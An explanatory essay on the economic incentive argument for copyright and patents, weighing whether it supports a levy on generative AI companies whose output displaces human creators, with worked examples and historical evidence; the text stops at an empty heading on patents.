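# Copyright and patent incentives, and whether they justify a levy on AI models that displace creators

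## Copyright, patents, levies and the argument to be tested

The state grants authors copyright, the exclusive right to copy and sell a particular expression, such as the text of a novel or the recording of a song. It grants inventors patents, which give them the exclusive right to use an invention for a limited term. The usual defence of both is the economic argument that people will not pay to create what others can copy for free, so the law bars copying for a time to let the creator earn money.

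Some authors, governments and AI companies now apply this reasoning to generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or other content on request. Developers build it from very large collections of human work, and some of its output competes with the people who made that work. These advocates propose a levy, a legally required charge on a product or service that goes into a fund for creators, whether or not anyone can trace a particular creator's work. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral, called for one in March 2026, the news agency AFP reported. The German government proposed another version to the European Commission later that year, according to KIberblick's *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (2026). Critics answer that such a charge protects incumbents from competition.

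### Costly to make, cheap to copy

A novelist may spend two years on a book, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), a volume by ten economists whom the U.S. Copyright Office convened, traces this problem to two properties of creative work. It is non-rival, meaning that one person's reading leaves no less for others. It is also hard to exclude people from, because without a law an author has little means of stopping strangers from reproducing the text.

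Suppose a novel costs $60,000 to produce, including the wages the writer gave up, and each e-book costs $1 to deliver. With 10,000 buyers, the publisher breaks even at $7 a copy, $1 for delivery and $6 towards the $60,000. A rival who copies the file has no such $60,000 to recover and can sell it for a little over $1. Competition then pushes the price towards $1, the publisher recovers almost none of the $60,000, and a writer who expects this may not start the book.

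An exclusive right keeps the rival out, but the higher price harms readers. When a book that costs $1 to deliver sells for $7, someone who would have paid $4 goes without it, and $3 of value is lost. Economists call this deadweight loss, the value lost when a price above cost turns away buyers who would have paid the cost. Someone who would have paid $12 buys the book at $7 and keeps the $5 difference, which is consumer surplus. Exclusive rights also burden later authors, who need access to existing works to build on them. Copyright policy therefore tries, in Lutes's economic terms, to give creators enough market power to recover their costs and no more.

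Inventions fit this pattern less well. *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel, 2024) cites a 1981 survey that estimated the cost of imitating an invention at about two-thirds of the cost of developing it. By that estimate, an imitator saves about a third of the development cost, while someone who copies a novel saves nearly all the cost of creating it. Much of the money is also spent after the original idea, on testing a drug or filming a script, and an exclusive right protects that spending as well as the inventor's or the writer's.

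### What each right forbids

Copyright begins when an author records a work, with no application, and commonly lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Until then, nobody else may copy the work, sell copies or make derivative works, such as a film of a book, without permission. Anyone may use the work's ideas, facts and style. In the United States, the rule of fair use permits some unlicensed copying, which courts judge partly by its effect on the market for the work. Many of the American lawsuits against AI developers depend on whether fair use applies.

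The line between expression and idea matters a good deal for AI. De Rassenfosse and colleagues imagine asking a model for a novel about children who can do magic. If the model names the children Harry and Hermione, the novel is probably an infringing derivative work. But a model could write any number of books on that theme with no apparent relation to a particular novel, and copyright gives earlier writers of magical fiction no claim over those books, however many readers the books attract.

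Unlike copyright, a patent requires an application, in which the inventor must explain how the invention works and define its limits in written claims. The right generally ends 20 years after the application. Within those limits, a patent reaches further than copyright, because the owner can enforce it even against someone who arrived at the same invention independently. Under copyright, two photographers may independently take much the same picture of the same bridge, and both may sell it.

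### How developers train and sell a model

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how developers train a model on large numbers of existing works. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. To train a language model, the developer feeds in a passage of text, and the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. A program compares these probabilities with the actual next word, then changes the weights slightly to make that word more likely. In one of the Office's examples, a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* begins "There are few people in England", so training raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". Developers repeat this procedure over enormous quantities of text, and they train models for images and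 sound on similar principles.

To write something new, the model takes the user's request, picks a probable next word, adds it to the text and repeats.

Developers have to copy works to train models on them, and they often do so without asking. Most of the litigation is about that copying. The finished weights do not record who contributed what. Lutes reported in early 2025 that researchers had found no practical way to measure how much a single novel or song lyric affects a model's output, so any scheme for paying creators has to divide the money by some rougher measure.

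Developers usually keep the weights on their own servers and sell access by monthly subscription or per unit of use. Some publish the weights instead, and anyone may then run the model without paying the developer. Training a model is very expensive and running it is cheap by comparison, so its cost structure is roughly that of a novel. But a developer that sells access needs copyright less because, as de Rassenfosse and colleagues observe, it can set the price of each use itself.

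Buyers of this service may stop buying from people. A recording artist who used to commission songs may take one from a model, and a songwriter loses the fee even if the new song resembles nothing the songwriter ever wrote. Displacement is the name for such losses: sales or work that human creators lose because buyers use AI output instead. (Market dilution, a related legal theory in the United States, would count a flood of non-infringing AI works as harm to the market for the works used in training.)

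### Levies, licences and taxes

Four kinds of payment tend to run together in public discussion.

| | Who sets the price | May the owner refuse? | What triggers payment | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated licence | Owner and developer | Yes | Use of the works in the contract | The owner |
| Statutory licence | The law, or a body it appoints | Usually not | Use of the works the law covers | Owners of those works, often through a collecting society |
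| Levy | The law | Not applicable if the levy grants no permission | Sale or use of a product or service | A fund for creators |
| Ordinary tax | The law | Not applicable | Whatever the law taxes | The general budget |

OpenAI has already negotiated AI licences with the Associated Press, the publisher Axel Springer and others. Lutes notes that such deals tend to involve owners with large catalogues and a practical means of keeping developers out, such as a paywall. A developer that had to bargain separately with millions of owners could spend more on bargaining than most of the works are worth to it. A collecting society, which gathers payments for many rightsholders and distributes them, reduces that expense and can still leave its members free to refuse a licence.

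A statutory licence, which American lawyers call a compulsory licence, is permission given by law to use a work without the owner's consent. Congress has adopted such licences where it judged that voluntary deals could not work effectively or efficiently, and the U.S. Copyright Office regards them as a last resort. SoundExchange, which collects royalties for the streaming of sound recordings, administers one.

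A statutory licence can be close to a levy in cash terms. De Rassenfosse and colleagues, for example, sketch a licence under which developers would pay a royalty scaled to their revenue, and owners would share it according to what their works earn elsewhere. But a licence gives the payer permission to copy, while a levy need not give the payer anything. The difference is clearest with an output-based levy, which depends on what a model generates or earns in use, not on the copying done in training. A company could owe such a levy wherever it sold its service, even if it had trained the model in a country where the copying was lawful. Senftleben (2025), in *Win-Win*, favours charging at the point of sale for another reason, which is that upfront payment would burden AI development.

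An ordinary tax on AI companies could raise the same sum. The government could then spend it on roads.

### Three reasons for charging

People who favour a charge on AI companies give at least three different reasons for it, frequently in the same paragraph.

One argument for a levy is that a developer who uses works of value should pay for them, as it pays for electricity. The developer would owe this even if no author lost a sale. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a report that seeks fair remuneration for the use of copyrighted work by generative AI, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *EU lawmakers and French senators push for tightening of AI copyright rules* (2026).

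A levy can instead compensate creators for lost sales. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, the copyright scholar Senftleben (2023) asks whether the law should compensate human authors for losing market share and income, and considers a levy as the means. The German proposal has a similar basis, since it would charge for AI content that competes with human works.

The remaining reason for a levy is to fund future work. Senftleben calls support for human authors a good investment in new directions in literature, art and music, arguing that AI systems have difficulty breaking with the material they were trained on. In the volume Lutes edited, economists add a reason closer to the AI industry's own interest, which is that later models may have less to learn from if people create less. Money raised for this purpose could go to a first-time novelist who has lost no sales and whose work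 no developer has used.

These reasons can justify charging different companies, as two hypothetical developers show. The first trains only on books whose copyright has expired and sells its model to advertising agencies, which then dismiss their copywriters. It would owe nothing under a levy for using protected works, but a great deal under a levy for lost sales. The second trains on every living novelist's work and sells a model that only sorts hospital records. It would owe a levy for use but not for lost sales, since its model takes no readers from the novelists. If the purpose is to fund future work, there is no particular reason to charge either developer more than any other business with money.

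Actual proposals mix the reasons. Mensch's levy would charge AI companies a share of revenue "reflecting their use of content publicly available online", but the proceeds would fund new content and support Europe's cultural sectors, so the reason for collecting the money differs from the reason for spending it. Senftleben describes an argument based on both use and loss, which holds that fairness requires paying authors because they supplied the material for a machine that then destroys demand for their labour.

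Only some of this is an argument about incentives. Paying now for a book that already exists cannot affect whether it was written, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues say that preserving revenue for existing products is not the goal of intellectual property. The incentive argument supports a payment only if it changes what people make in future, either because they expect to earn more or because the money gives them the means to work. A claim to payment for use may rest on fairness alone, and could hold even if every premise below were false.

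### The argument in five premises

Laid out in full, the incentive argument for a levy runs as follows.

1. **Without protected income, people make too few works.** "Too few" here means that some works never appear although the public would have valued them at more than they cost to make. It does not mean that creation stops.

2. **Income lost to AI competition weakens creation as income lost to copying does.** A songwriter may lose a $500 fee because someone pirated a song, or because a client took a different song from a model. Either way the songwriter is $500 poorer, and the premise is that the two losses do the same damage to the supply of new songs.

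3. **AI takes a substantial part of that income.** The relevant quantity is the income that creators would otherwise have earned, which may be much smaller than the total volume of AI output. A singer who could never have afforded a songwriter takes nothing from songwriters by using a model.

4. **The works lost are worth more than what cheaper AI output gives the public.** On one side of the comparison stand the human works that nobody makes because the income has gone, together with whatever later creators would have built on them. On the other stands the consumer surplus from AI output, including its value to people who previously bought nothing at all.

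5. **A levy restores the incentive at a lower cost than the alternatives.** Those alternatives include a right to refuse training, negotiated or statutory licences, grants out of general taxation, and leaving things as they are. The costs of a levy include administration and any rise in the price of AI services that turns users away.

The incentive case for a levy depends on all five premises. The protectionist objection, that a levy shields established creators from cheaper rivals at the public's expense, challenges premises 2 and 4.

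## The incentive argument for copyright and patents

Premise 1 is that without protected income, people make too few works. Economists developed the theory behind it for inventions and later applied it to books. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated an invention as information, such as the discovery that a certain metal withstands high heat. Discovering this may take years of tests, but telling one more manufacturer costs next to nothing. Once it is known, the public therefore gains most if every manufacturer may use it for free. But a laboratory that expects to give its results away has no financial reason to run the tests.

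Without legal protection, the laboratory cannot simply sell what it has learned, because the first buyer can resell the information to others for less. It could keep the discovery secret and make heat-resistant parts itself, though other firms might make better use of it. Bargaining is difficult even with a single buyer, who cannot tell what the information is worth until the laboratory reveals it, and by then has it for nothing. A patent lets the laboratory publish the discovery and still charge for its use. But the charge turns some users away, and Arrow concluded that a property right leaves information underused "precisely to the extent that it is successful" in paying the inventor.

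Arrow expected that too little research would be done even with patents. Research is risky, and nobody will insure a project against failure, because an insured team would have less reason to work for success. A patent also lets an inventor capture only part of an invention's value. For example, a second inventor who hears about a heat-resistant metal and tests related metals is using the discovery without paying for it. A law that charged for every such use would be hopelessly complex.

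Landes and Posner (1989), in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, extended the argument to books, films and songs. They stress that authors and publishers spend money before they know whether anyone will buy. Suppose a publisher brings out ten books at $20,000 each and only one sells. That book has to earn $200,000 for the publisher to break even. A copier can wait to see which book succeeds and copy only that one, without paying for the writing or the nine failures.

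### One book at three costs

Suppose that a book costs nothing to copy and that 10,000 people would read it if it were free. The number of readers falls steadily as the price rises, reaching zero at $10, so P = 10 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of readers in thousands.

If anyone may copy the book, competition drives the price to zero, so all 10,000 people read it and the author earns nothing. Together the readers would have paid up to ½ × $10 × 10,000, or $50,000, and since they pay nothing, all of it is consumer surplus.

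An author with an exclusive right will choose the price that brings in the most money. At $4 the book has 6,000 buyers and earns $24,000, and at $6 it has 4,000 buyers and earns the same. The best price is $5, which brings in $25,000 from 5,000 buyers. Those buyers keep a consumer surplus of $12,500. Another 5,000 people would have paid something less than $5, so they go without the book. Their loss, also $12,500, is the deadweight loss.

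Whether the right is worth having depends on the cost of writing the book, including the wages the author gives up. The table shows the book's total value to readers and the author, minus that cost.

| Cost of writing | Free copying | Exclusive right |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50,000 | $37,500 |
| $20,000 | $0, no book | $17,500 |
| $40,000 | $0, no book | $0, no book |

If the book costs $20,000 to write, the right works as its defenders say. The author writes the book only because of the expected $25,000, and everyone is better off. An author who would have written for pleasure, at no cost, produces the same book with or without the right, so the right only moves $25,000 from readers to the author and costs readers another $12,500 that no one gains. If the book costs $40,000 to write, the right is too weak. Readers value the book at more than that, but the author cannot collect enough from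 them to cover the cost.

One law has to cover all these authors, because no official can find out what each book cost to write. Suppose there are 100 books with the demand above, of which 40 cost $20,000 each and would not be written without an exclusive right, while the other 60 would be written anyway. The right gains 40 × $17,500, or $700,000, on the first group and loses 60 × $12,500, or $750,000, on the second, for a net loss of $50,000. With 50 books of each kind, it gains $875,000 and loses $625,000. It breaks even when about 42 of the 100 books depend on it. Premise 1 is therefore a claim about proportions, which can't be established or refuted by examples of writers who do or don't need the money.

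The break-even point also depends on the size of the deadweight loss. In a 2009 article for the Cato Institute, the economist Stan Liebowitz argues that this loss is small for books. If so, copyright in books could be worthwhile even if most of them would have appeared without it.

### How long a right should last

Legislators can adjust the reward by changing how long the right lasts. In the late 1960s Nordhaus, in *The Optimal Life of a Patent*, and then in a book of 1969, worked out what the best length would depend on. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016), in *Patents and Research Investments*, restate the model in simpler form. A firm goes ahead with a research project if

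p × t × π ≥ c,

where p is the chance of success, t the number of years of patent protection, π the yearly profit from a successful invention while the patent lasts, and c the cost of the research. (The formula assumes that the invention stays useful for at least t years and leaves out interest.) A project that costs $12 million, has an even chance of success and would earn $2 million a year needs a patent of at least 12 years. Under a 20-year term the firm goes ahead, and buyers pay the monopoly price for eight years longer than was necessary.

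Suppose the legislature lengthens the term from 20 years to 21. The public gains the inventions that firms would attempt only with the extra year. But it also pays monopoly prices for one more year on every invention that firms would have made anyway and that people still use. The best term is the one at which another year would add as much to the losses as to the gains. This term may differ between industries. If, without patents, firms would still write most software but would abandon many drugs, drug patents should last longer.

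The calculation requires an estimate of how many more inventions each added year of protection brings, and Budish and colleagues found that nearly half a century of research had produced essentially no credible evidence on that number. Nordhaus also assumed that inventions happen at a fixed time. *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term* drops this assumption and finds that very short patents are bad for everyone, so the trade-off begins only above some minimum term. If lengthening a patent from five years to seven leads a firm to invent something four years sooner, the patent also expires two years sooner, and the public gets both the invention and the low price earlier.

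### Strong rights and later work

Even if deadweight loss were zero, stronger copyright would not always lead to more books. Landes and Posner point out that authors make new works partly out of old ones, borrowing plots, characters and, in music, chord progressions. Their example is a novel about young lovers from feuding families. If the first author to use that idea owned it, each later author would have to buy permission, disguise the borrowing or think of something else. All of these cost money, and beyond some level of protection the added cost could prevent more books than the added income encourages.

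Landes and Posner suggest that if authors did not know whether they would come first or later, nearly all would agree to protect expression and leave ideas free, which is roughly what copyright law does. Once authors know their position, those who expect others to borrow from them more than they borrow will prefer stronger rights. The first generation has the least reason to accept limits because it has nobody to borrow from.

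They explain the freedom to create independently in a similar way. A writer cannot check billions of pages to make sure a paragraph resembles none of them. Someone who arrives at the same paragraph independently has also done all the work of writing it, and in their account, copyright exists to stop people from avoiding that work by copying.

In Arrow's model, a business that is safe from competition generally has less to gain by inventing, which is a further reason to separate a right in a new product from protection against new competitors. Suppose the demand curve is the same as in the example above, and an invention cuts the cost of making a product from $6 to $4. In a competitive industry, the price is $6 and firms sell 4,000 units, so an inventor with a patent can charge them $2 a unit and earn $8,000. A monopolist protected from new competitors already earns $4,000 by selling 2,000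 units at $8. With the invention it would sell 3,000 units at $7 and earn $9,000, a gain of only $5,000. Arrow grants, however, that a monopolist may find it easier to keep the gains from an invention to itself.

### Enough reward to call the work forth

The argument so far supports a reward large enough to get a work made, which may be far less than the work is worth. For this reason, Arditti (1966), in *A Word on Optimal Patent Life*, proposed that patents vary in length, each lasting long enough to make its research project worth starting "and no more". In the one-book example, an author who needs $20,000 could earn it by charging about 7,200 readers about $2.76 each, which would reduce the deadweight loss from $12,500 to about $3,800. The law does not set book prices, but a shorter term also reduces both the reward and the loss, though less precisely.

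Landes and Posner use the economist Ronald Coase's theorem as an example of an idea that would have been enormously expensive to pay for at full value. The theorem shows how private bargaining can resolve conflicts over side effects such as pollution, and other economists have used it ever since. If Coase had owned the theorem, and not just the article that explained it, his royalties would probably have far exceeded the cost of working it out. Landes and Posner expect that letting people own ideas in this way would set off a rush to claim them, diverting effort from writing.

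Under the incentive argument, a company's profit from other people's work does not determine how much it should pay them. If readers value a book at $50,000 but its author wrote it for pleasure, the payment needed to get it written was still zero.

The reward creators need also falls when creating becomes cheaper, as de Rassenfosse and colleagues observe. If AI tools cut the cost of the $20,000 book to $10,000, a right or a levy payment worth $10,000 would be enough. If they cut the cost of the $40,000 book to $24,000, existing copyright would be enough. In both cases, creators could lose some income to AI without writing less. Creators whose costs have not fallen would still need as much as before.

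A serious argument for paying more than the minimum is that the payer seldom knows what the minimum is. An author who can expect the book's full $50,000 value will write it whenever it costs less than that, so the payer doesn't need to know the cost. If the reward is capped at $20,000, a book that costs $40,000 to write won't be written. A larger reward therefore leads to more of the expensive works, but it also means overpaying for the cheap ones.

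### Works that already exist

Incentives can affect only decisions that people have yet to make. England's first copyright statute, of 1709–10, gave the author of a new book the sole right to print it for 14 years, and for another 14 if the author was still alive when the first term ended. For books already in print, it gave 21 years. Arnold Plant, a British economist who criticised copyright and patents in two 1934 articles, noted that writers of existing books had almost always transferred their rights to others, in a passage reproduced on the blog neilseconomics (2019). The 21-year term therefore went mostly to people who had not written the books, and it could not have encouraged anyone to write them because they already existed.

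Payment for finished work can still affect incentives if it changes what people expect. A novelist who sees the state cancel rights in last year's novels may reasonably doubt that rights in next year's will last. De Rassenfosse and colleagues give the example of proposals to waive intellectual property rights in COVID-19 technologies. The vaccines already existed, so a waiver could not have undone the research, but some observers worried that drug companies would invest less before the next pandemic.

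The same test applies to money from AI companies. A single payment for books that developers had already copied could encourage new writing if authors took it as a sign of how the law would treat their next book. A yearly levy that also paid for new books could encourage writing more directly, because authors could count on a share when deciding whether to start one. The effect would depend on the size of the share and on whether writing more, or better, increased it.

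### What people would create anyway

Landes and Posner list many other rewards that can take the place of exclusive rights. The original publisher has the market to itself until copies appear. A copy may be worse than the original, as with a painting. A seller can make buyers promise not to copy. It can also charge more to buyers who will copy, as journal publishers do with libraries. Professors who publish earn higher salaries, consultants who publish attract clients, and some people write for the reputation.

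Landes and Posner doubt that these rewards are enough. Copying has become faster and better, which shortens the head start, and private contracts are difficult to enforce once a work has thousands of buyers. People would also adapt to the lack of copyright in wasteful ways. Publishers would avoid announcing new books in advance and would favour short-lived fads that pay off before copies appear. Landes and Posner answer the objection that English publishing flourished for centuries before 1710 by arguing that copies were then relatively expensive to make, and that the Stationers' Company, the London printers' guild, held a monopoly that worked much like copyright. They concede, however, that it may be difficult to determine whether copyright is a good thing on balance.

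Plant was more sceptical. Jeremy Bentham had written that a person with no hope of reaping "will not take the trouble to sow", and other economists of the time agreed. In the patent article, which neilseconomics also quotes, Plant complained that they had all forgotten to ask what inventors would do without patents. He argued that talented people would make something else, and that the public loses that other product when the prospect of a monopoly draws them into inventing.

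The one-book example only partly answers this objection. The $20,000 cost of writing includes the author's lost wages, so it counts the work the author gave up at its market price. But if that work was teaching, and it was worth much more to pupils than it paid, $20,000 is too low and the case for the right is weaker than it looks.

Plant's critique of copyright also cited the nineteenth-century United States, where the law gave British authors no protection but some American publishers paid them anyway. Plant relied on an 1878 British Royal Commission report, according to an abstract by Liebowitz on the blog barnoldlaw (2015). In *Paradise Lost or Fantasy Island*, Liebowitz re-examined the evidence and found that the leading American publishers paid British authors little or nothing until the publishers agreed not to compete with one another's editions. Even then, many authors received nothing,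 and the rest received considerably less than copyright would have brought them. The agreement, of a kind antitrust law now forbids, gave each publisher something like a private exclusive right, so the episode is poor evidence that authors can do well when anyone can copy their work.

The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine want to abolish both copyright and patents, and they argue for this at length in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008). In *The Case against Patents* (2013), they accept that a patent can strengthen one inventor's incentive when everything else stays the same. They object that each inventor also faces everybody else's patents, so the net effect on invention can be negative. They would rather support innovation by other means where there is evidence that the market supplies too little of it.

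They also have a theory of how creators could earn money under free copying. The free-software campaigner Richard Stallman, reviewing one of their earlier papers, explains that buyers who understood the consequences of free copying would still pay a high price for the first copy, because they could make more copies and sell them while they were scarce. The value of the first copy therefore depends on how long the scarcity lasts. It is worth a good deal if a printer takes a year to make 10,000 copies, but very little if one buyer can post a file that 10,000 people download that evening, because the price then falls to zero almost at once. Landes and Posner make essentially this reply to the idea that creators could recover the value of later copies in the price of early ones.

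Other economists disagreed about the theory. The Minneapolis Fed's *Was Napster Right* reports that Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate known for work on growth, called the paper "an eye-opener", while Benjamin Klein found it unrealistic and Paul Romer considered its logic flawed. On patents, Brookings' *The Patent System* argues that many of the concerns are valid but do not show that abolition would bring more innovation. It favours narrower software patents and measures against firms that buy patents mainly to sue. For works that anyone can copy in seconds, the abolitionists' strongest argument against copyright is probably that many people would create without being paid, though evidence is needed to show how many.

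### Patrons, prizes and buyouts

An exclusive right pays the creator by making the work expensive to use, which other methods avoid. If a patron or a public agency paid the author $20,000 in advance and the book were then free, all 10,000 people could read it and the net gain would be $30,000, against $17,500 under the exclusive right. Even the $40,000 book would be worth paying for, with a net gain of $10,000. Taxes also do economic harm, but Kremer (1998) points out in *Patent Buyouts* that a monopoly price works like a tax too, which can reach several thousand percent on a single drug. Raising the same money through ordinary taxes would almost always do less harm.

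Patrons lack information, because they must decide which books to support before anyone has read them and may not even be able to imagine some inventions. Someone paid in advance may work slowly or follow private interests, and groups with political influence may lobby for a larger share of the money. Arrow recognised some of these problems but still concluded that governments and universities should pay for much research, as they already did. He thought that individual talent often mattered more than the organisation around it, and suggested contracts with individual inventors, who could rent the equipment they needed.

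A prize pays only for results, so recipients aren't tempted to take the money and do little. But the sponsor has to know what to ask for. Britain could offer £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea because everyone understood the problem, but nobody could have written the terms of a prize for an unknown kind of novel. The winner also depends on the sponsor's good faith, and the inventor of the marine chronometer had trouble collecting the longitude prize. A fixed reward for each invention has a different problem. Kremer imagines General Motors bolting a useless piece of metal onto a Chevrolet and claiming a reward because the car sold well. A fund that paid a fixed sum per song would invite similar abuse.

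Kremer's own proposal combines a patent with a prize. An inventor first obtains a patent and then asks the government to auction it. Competing firms submit sealed bids, which show roughly what the patent is worth to a private owner. The government offers the inventor that amount multiplied by a fixed markup, and the inventor may refuse and keep the patent. If the inventor accepts, the government usually lets everyone use the invention. In a few cases, chosen at random, it sells the patent to the highest bidder instead, so firms have a reason to bid what they think the patent is worth.

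Kremer suggests a markup of at least two, on evidence that inventions are worth at least twice as much to society as to their owners. The one-book example has exactly this ratio. Bidders would offer up to $25,000 for the exclusive right, the government would pay $50,000, and the $40,000 book would go ahead. The $20,000 book would also receive $50,000, so the scheme pays much more than the minimum in order to fund the costlier book. Its main weakness, in Kremer's view, is that an inventor could bribe firms to bid high. Basing the offer on the third-highest bid would make this harder. Kremer recommends starting with medicines, which are usually cheap to manufacture and whose prices would fall sharply without patents.

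Governments have tried buyouts before. In 1839 France bought the patent on the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, from Louis Daguerre, who had failed to find a private buyer at 200,000 francs. France paid Daguerre a pension of 6,000 francs a year and his partner 4,000, and made the process free to use everywhere except England. Within months the instructions were available in a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved the lenses and the chemistry.

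A worse experience befell Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed. South Carolina agreed in 1802 to buy the rights for $50,000. The next year it stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid and had Whitney arrested, before the legislature reversed course in 1804. North Carolina and Tennessee taxed cotton gins and passed the proceeds to Whitney. This arrangement was close to a levy, except that it had a single recipient. Kremer concludes from the South Carolina case that once an invention exists, a government may be tempted not to pay for it. Creators who relied on a public fund instead of an exclusive right would run the same risk.

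### Desert and natural rights

None of this decides whether creators have a moral claim to be paid. Some people hold that authors deserve a share of the value their hard work produced, or that they own a novel as a carpenter owns a chair. The American journalist William Leggett rejected the second view, writing that authors have "no natural right of property in their published works" (reproduced in C4SIF's *William Leggett on Intellectual Property*, 2012). An author who wrote for pleasure, or who finished the book 30 years ago, may still have a fair complaint against a company that profits from the book and pays nothing. Anyone who makes that complaint has to defend it as a matter of justice and say who owes how much, because neither can be worked out from the calculations above.

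## Whether stronger protection produces more new work

Economists have had few good chances to test premise 1. Most rich countries have had copyright and patents for generations, on similar terms, and modern copyright lasts so long that researchers rarely see it expire on recent works. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser point out in a Cato Institute research brief that legislatures usually change the length of copyright under pressure from lobbyists. A country with a flourishing film industry might therefore have long copyright because that industry lobbied for it.

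The more convincing studies use natural experiments, in which an event such as a war changes the law for some creators but not others, for reasons unrelated to how much they were producing. Researchers then compare how much each group's output changed. Suppose new operas rise from 10 to 18 a year in a state that adopts copyright, and from 10 to 13 in a neighbouring state that doesn't. The estimated effect is 5 operas a year, because the other 3 would probably have been written anyway.

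### A first copyright law

In 1801 Lombardy and Venetia, which had fallen to Napoleon early, adopted the French copyright law, which gave composers exclusive rights to their operas. Other Italian states came under French influence later and adopted a civil code that contained no copyright. Giorcelli and Moser (2020), in *Copyrights and Creativity*, used the timing of Napoleon's victories to compare opera production in states with and without copyright. The states that adopted copyright produced significantly more new operas than the others. Their operas were also more successful at the time and stayed in performance longer.

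This study gives the most direct support for the claim that a first copyright law leads to new work. But its evidence comes from a handful of states, and French rule changed more than copyright. Composers might also have taken operas they would have written anyway to Milan instead of Naples, which would raise Lombardy's count without increasing Italy's total.

Higher income can also lead a creator to work less. MacGarvie and Moser (2015), in *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship*, recount how Giuseppe Verdi used copyright to make a fortune, then cut back on the "exhausting drudgery" of composing. Verdi wrote 14 operas in the 1840s, seven in the 1850s and two in the 1860s. Nearly all his most influential operas, including *Rigoletto* and *Aida*, came after 1850, so the income may have led him to write fewer but better operas.

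### Longer terms

Britain lengthened copyright in 1814 almost by accident, through an act meant to restore a requirement that publishers deposit copies of new books with research libraries. Deposits had fallen by 40 percent after a court ruling weakened the requirement. The act also extended copyright from 28 years to the author's lifetime, if the author outlived that term, and from 14 years to 28 for books whose authors had died.

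Publishers paid authors more after the change. MacGarvie and Moser searched publishers' ledgers and letters for payments to 105 authors for 207 works of fiction between 1800 and 1829. The median payment rose from about £84 to £166 in constant prices. Much of the rise in the average came from Walter Scott, whose first novel appeared in 1814, but without Scott the median still rose by 59 percent. Most of the increase was in lump sums paid in advance for the whole life of the copyright, which is what one would expect if publishers were paying for the added years.

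However, the study has no comparison group because all authors gained from the act. The wars with Napoleon also ended a year later, which may have affected payments. In an earlier set of 93 payments to Scottish authors, fees rose between 1746 and 1800 for reasons unrelated to changes in copyright. The ledgers record what authors were paid, but they don't show whether higher pay led anyone to write more novels.

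The evidence on what readers paid is better. Li, MacGarvie and Moser (2018), in *Dead poets' property*, compared the prices of books by dead authors, whose copyright term doubled, with those of books by living authors, whose term increased by less. Doubling the term was associated with a price increase of roughly 50 percent. Publishers could sell an expensive edition to keen readers first and a cheap one to everyone else later, and a longer copyright let them delay the cheap edition. The comparison assumes that prices for the two kinds of book would otherwise have moved together, though tastes in dead authors can also change.

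In 1998 Congress extended copyright by 20 years, to 70 years after the author's death. Eric Eldred, who published out-of-copyright books on the internet, challenged the law in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*. Seventeen economists, including Arrow and Coase, filed a brief supporting him. They argued that the added years were worth almost nothing to anyone deciding whether to write, because the money would arrive so late.

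Suppose an author publishes a book 30 years before dying and earns $1,000 from it every year it is in copyright. At 7 percent interest, 80 years of royalties are worth $14,222 at publication, and 100 years are worth $14,269. The extra 20 years add $47, or about 0.3 percent. At 3 percent interest they add about 4.6 percent, but very few books earn as much in their eightieth year as in their first. In June 1836 the publisher Longman paid Amelia Opie a little over £1 for *The Father and Daughter*, which first appeared in 1801.

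The Supreme Court still upheld the extension in 2003. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later replied to the brief that even a small rise in expected income could lead to many new works if enough authors were just short of breaking even. Present-value arithmetic can't rule this out, but the opera study counts against it, because Giorcelli and Moser found no benefit from extending copyright beyond the composer's life. MacGarvie and Moser doubt that their British result would apply to today's terms, which are already so long that extending them may not make writing more profitable.

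Copyright does make some older books harder for readers to buy. Research by Paul Heald and Imke Reimers, which Biasi and Moser (2016) cite in a draft of *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, found that books slightly less than 95 years old, which are still in copyright in the United States, are less likely to be on sale than slightly older books that anyone may reprint.

### Cheaper books and later science

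Copyright can also hold back people who build on earlier work, and the Second World War provided a way to measure this. In 1942 the American government seized German-owned copyrights as enemy property and licensed American publishers to reprint German science books. Each licence lasted six months, after which the government could give the book to another firm, so a publisher that charged too much risked a cheaper rival. This was in effect a statutory licence, since the publishers paid royalties that the government collected for the original owners.

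Prices fell by 25 percent on average. The German publisher Springer had sold Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry, a basic reference for chemists, for $2,000 a set, and the American reprint cost $400. More than 600 sets went to laboratories and researchers.

Biasi and Moser (2021), in the published version of *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, tested whether scientists then made more use of the reprinted books. American science was growing quickly after the war, so citations might have risen anyway. To account for this, they compared citations by authors writing in English, most of whom lived in the United States, with citations to the same books by authors writing in other languages. They also tracked Swiss books in chemistry and mathematics. Swiss scientists were also leaders in these fields and wrote mainly in German, but their books kept their copyright because Switzerland was neutral.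 Combining the two comparisons, they found that English-language citations to the reprinted books rose by an additional 67 percent. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) puts the effect at about one extra citation per book every five years.

Libraries seem to explain much of the gain. By 1956 many poorer libraries in the South and West held the reprinted books, while the Swiss books remained concentrated in two wealthy research libraries. Scientists within 25 miles of a reprinted book began to cite the reprints more than scientists farther away did. Price had a larger effect in mathematics, where researchers need little besides books and paper, than in chemistry, where they also need a laboratory. Patents that drew on the reprinted books rose by 15 percent.

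The exact effect of price is less certain. Biasi and Moser estimate that each 10 percent cut in price brought 46 percent more citations. At that rate, the average cut of 25 percent would have brought 115 percent more, well above the 67 percent they measured. A larger limitation is that the programme reprinted existing books from an enemy country. The results show how copyright can burden later researchers, but not how many science books people would write if they expected governments to license them in this way.

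### Patents

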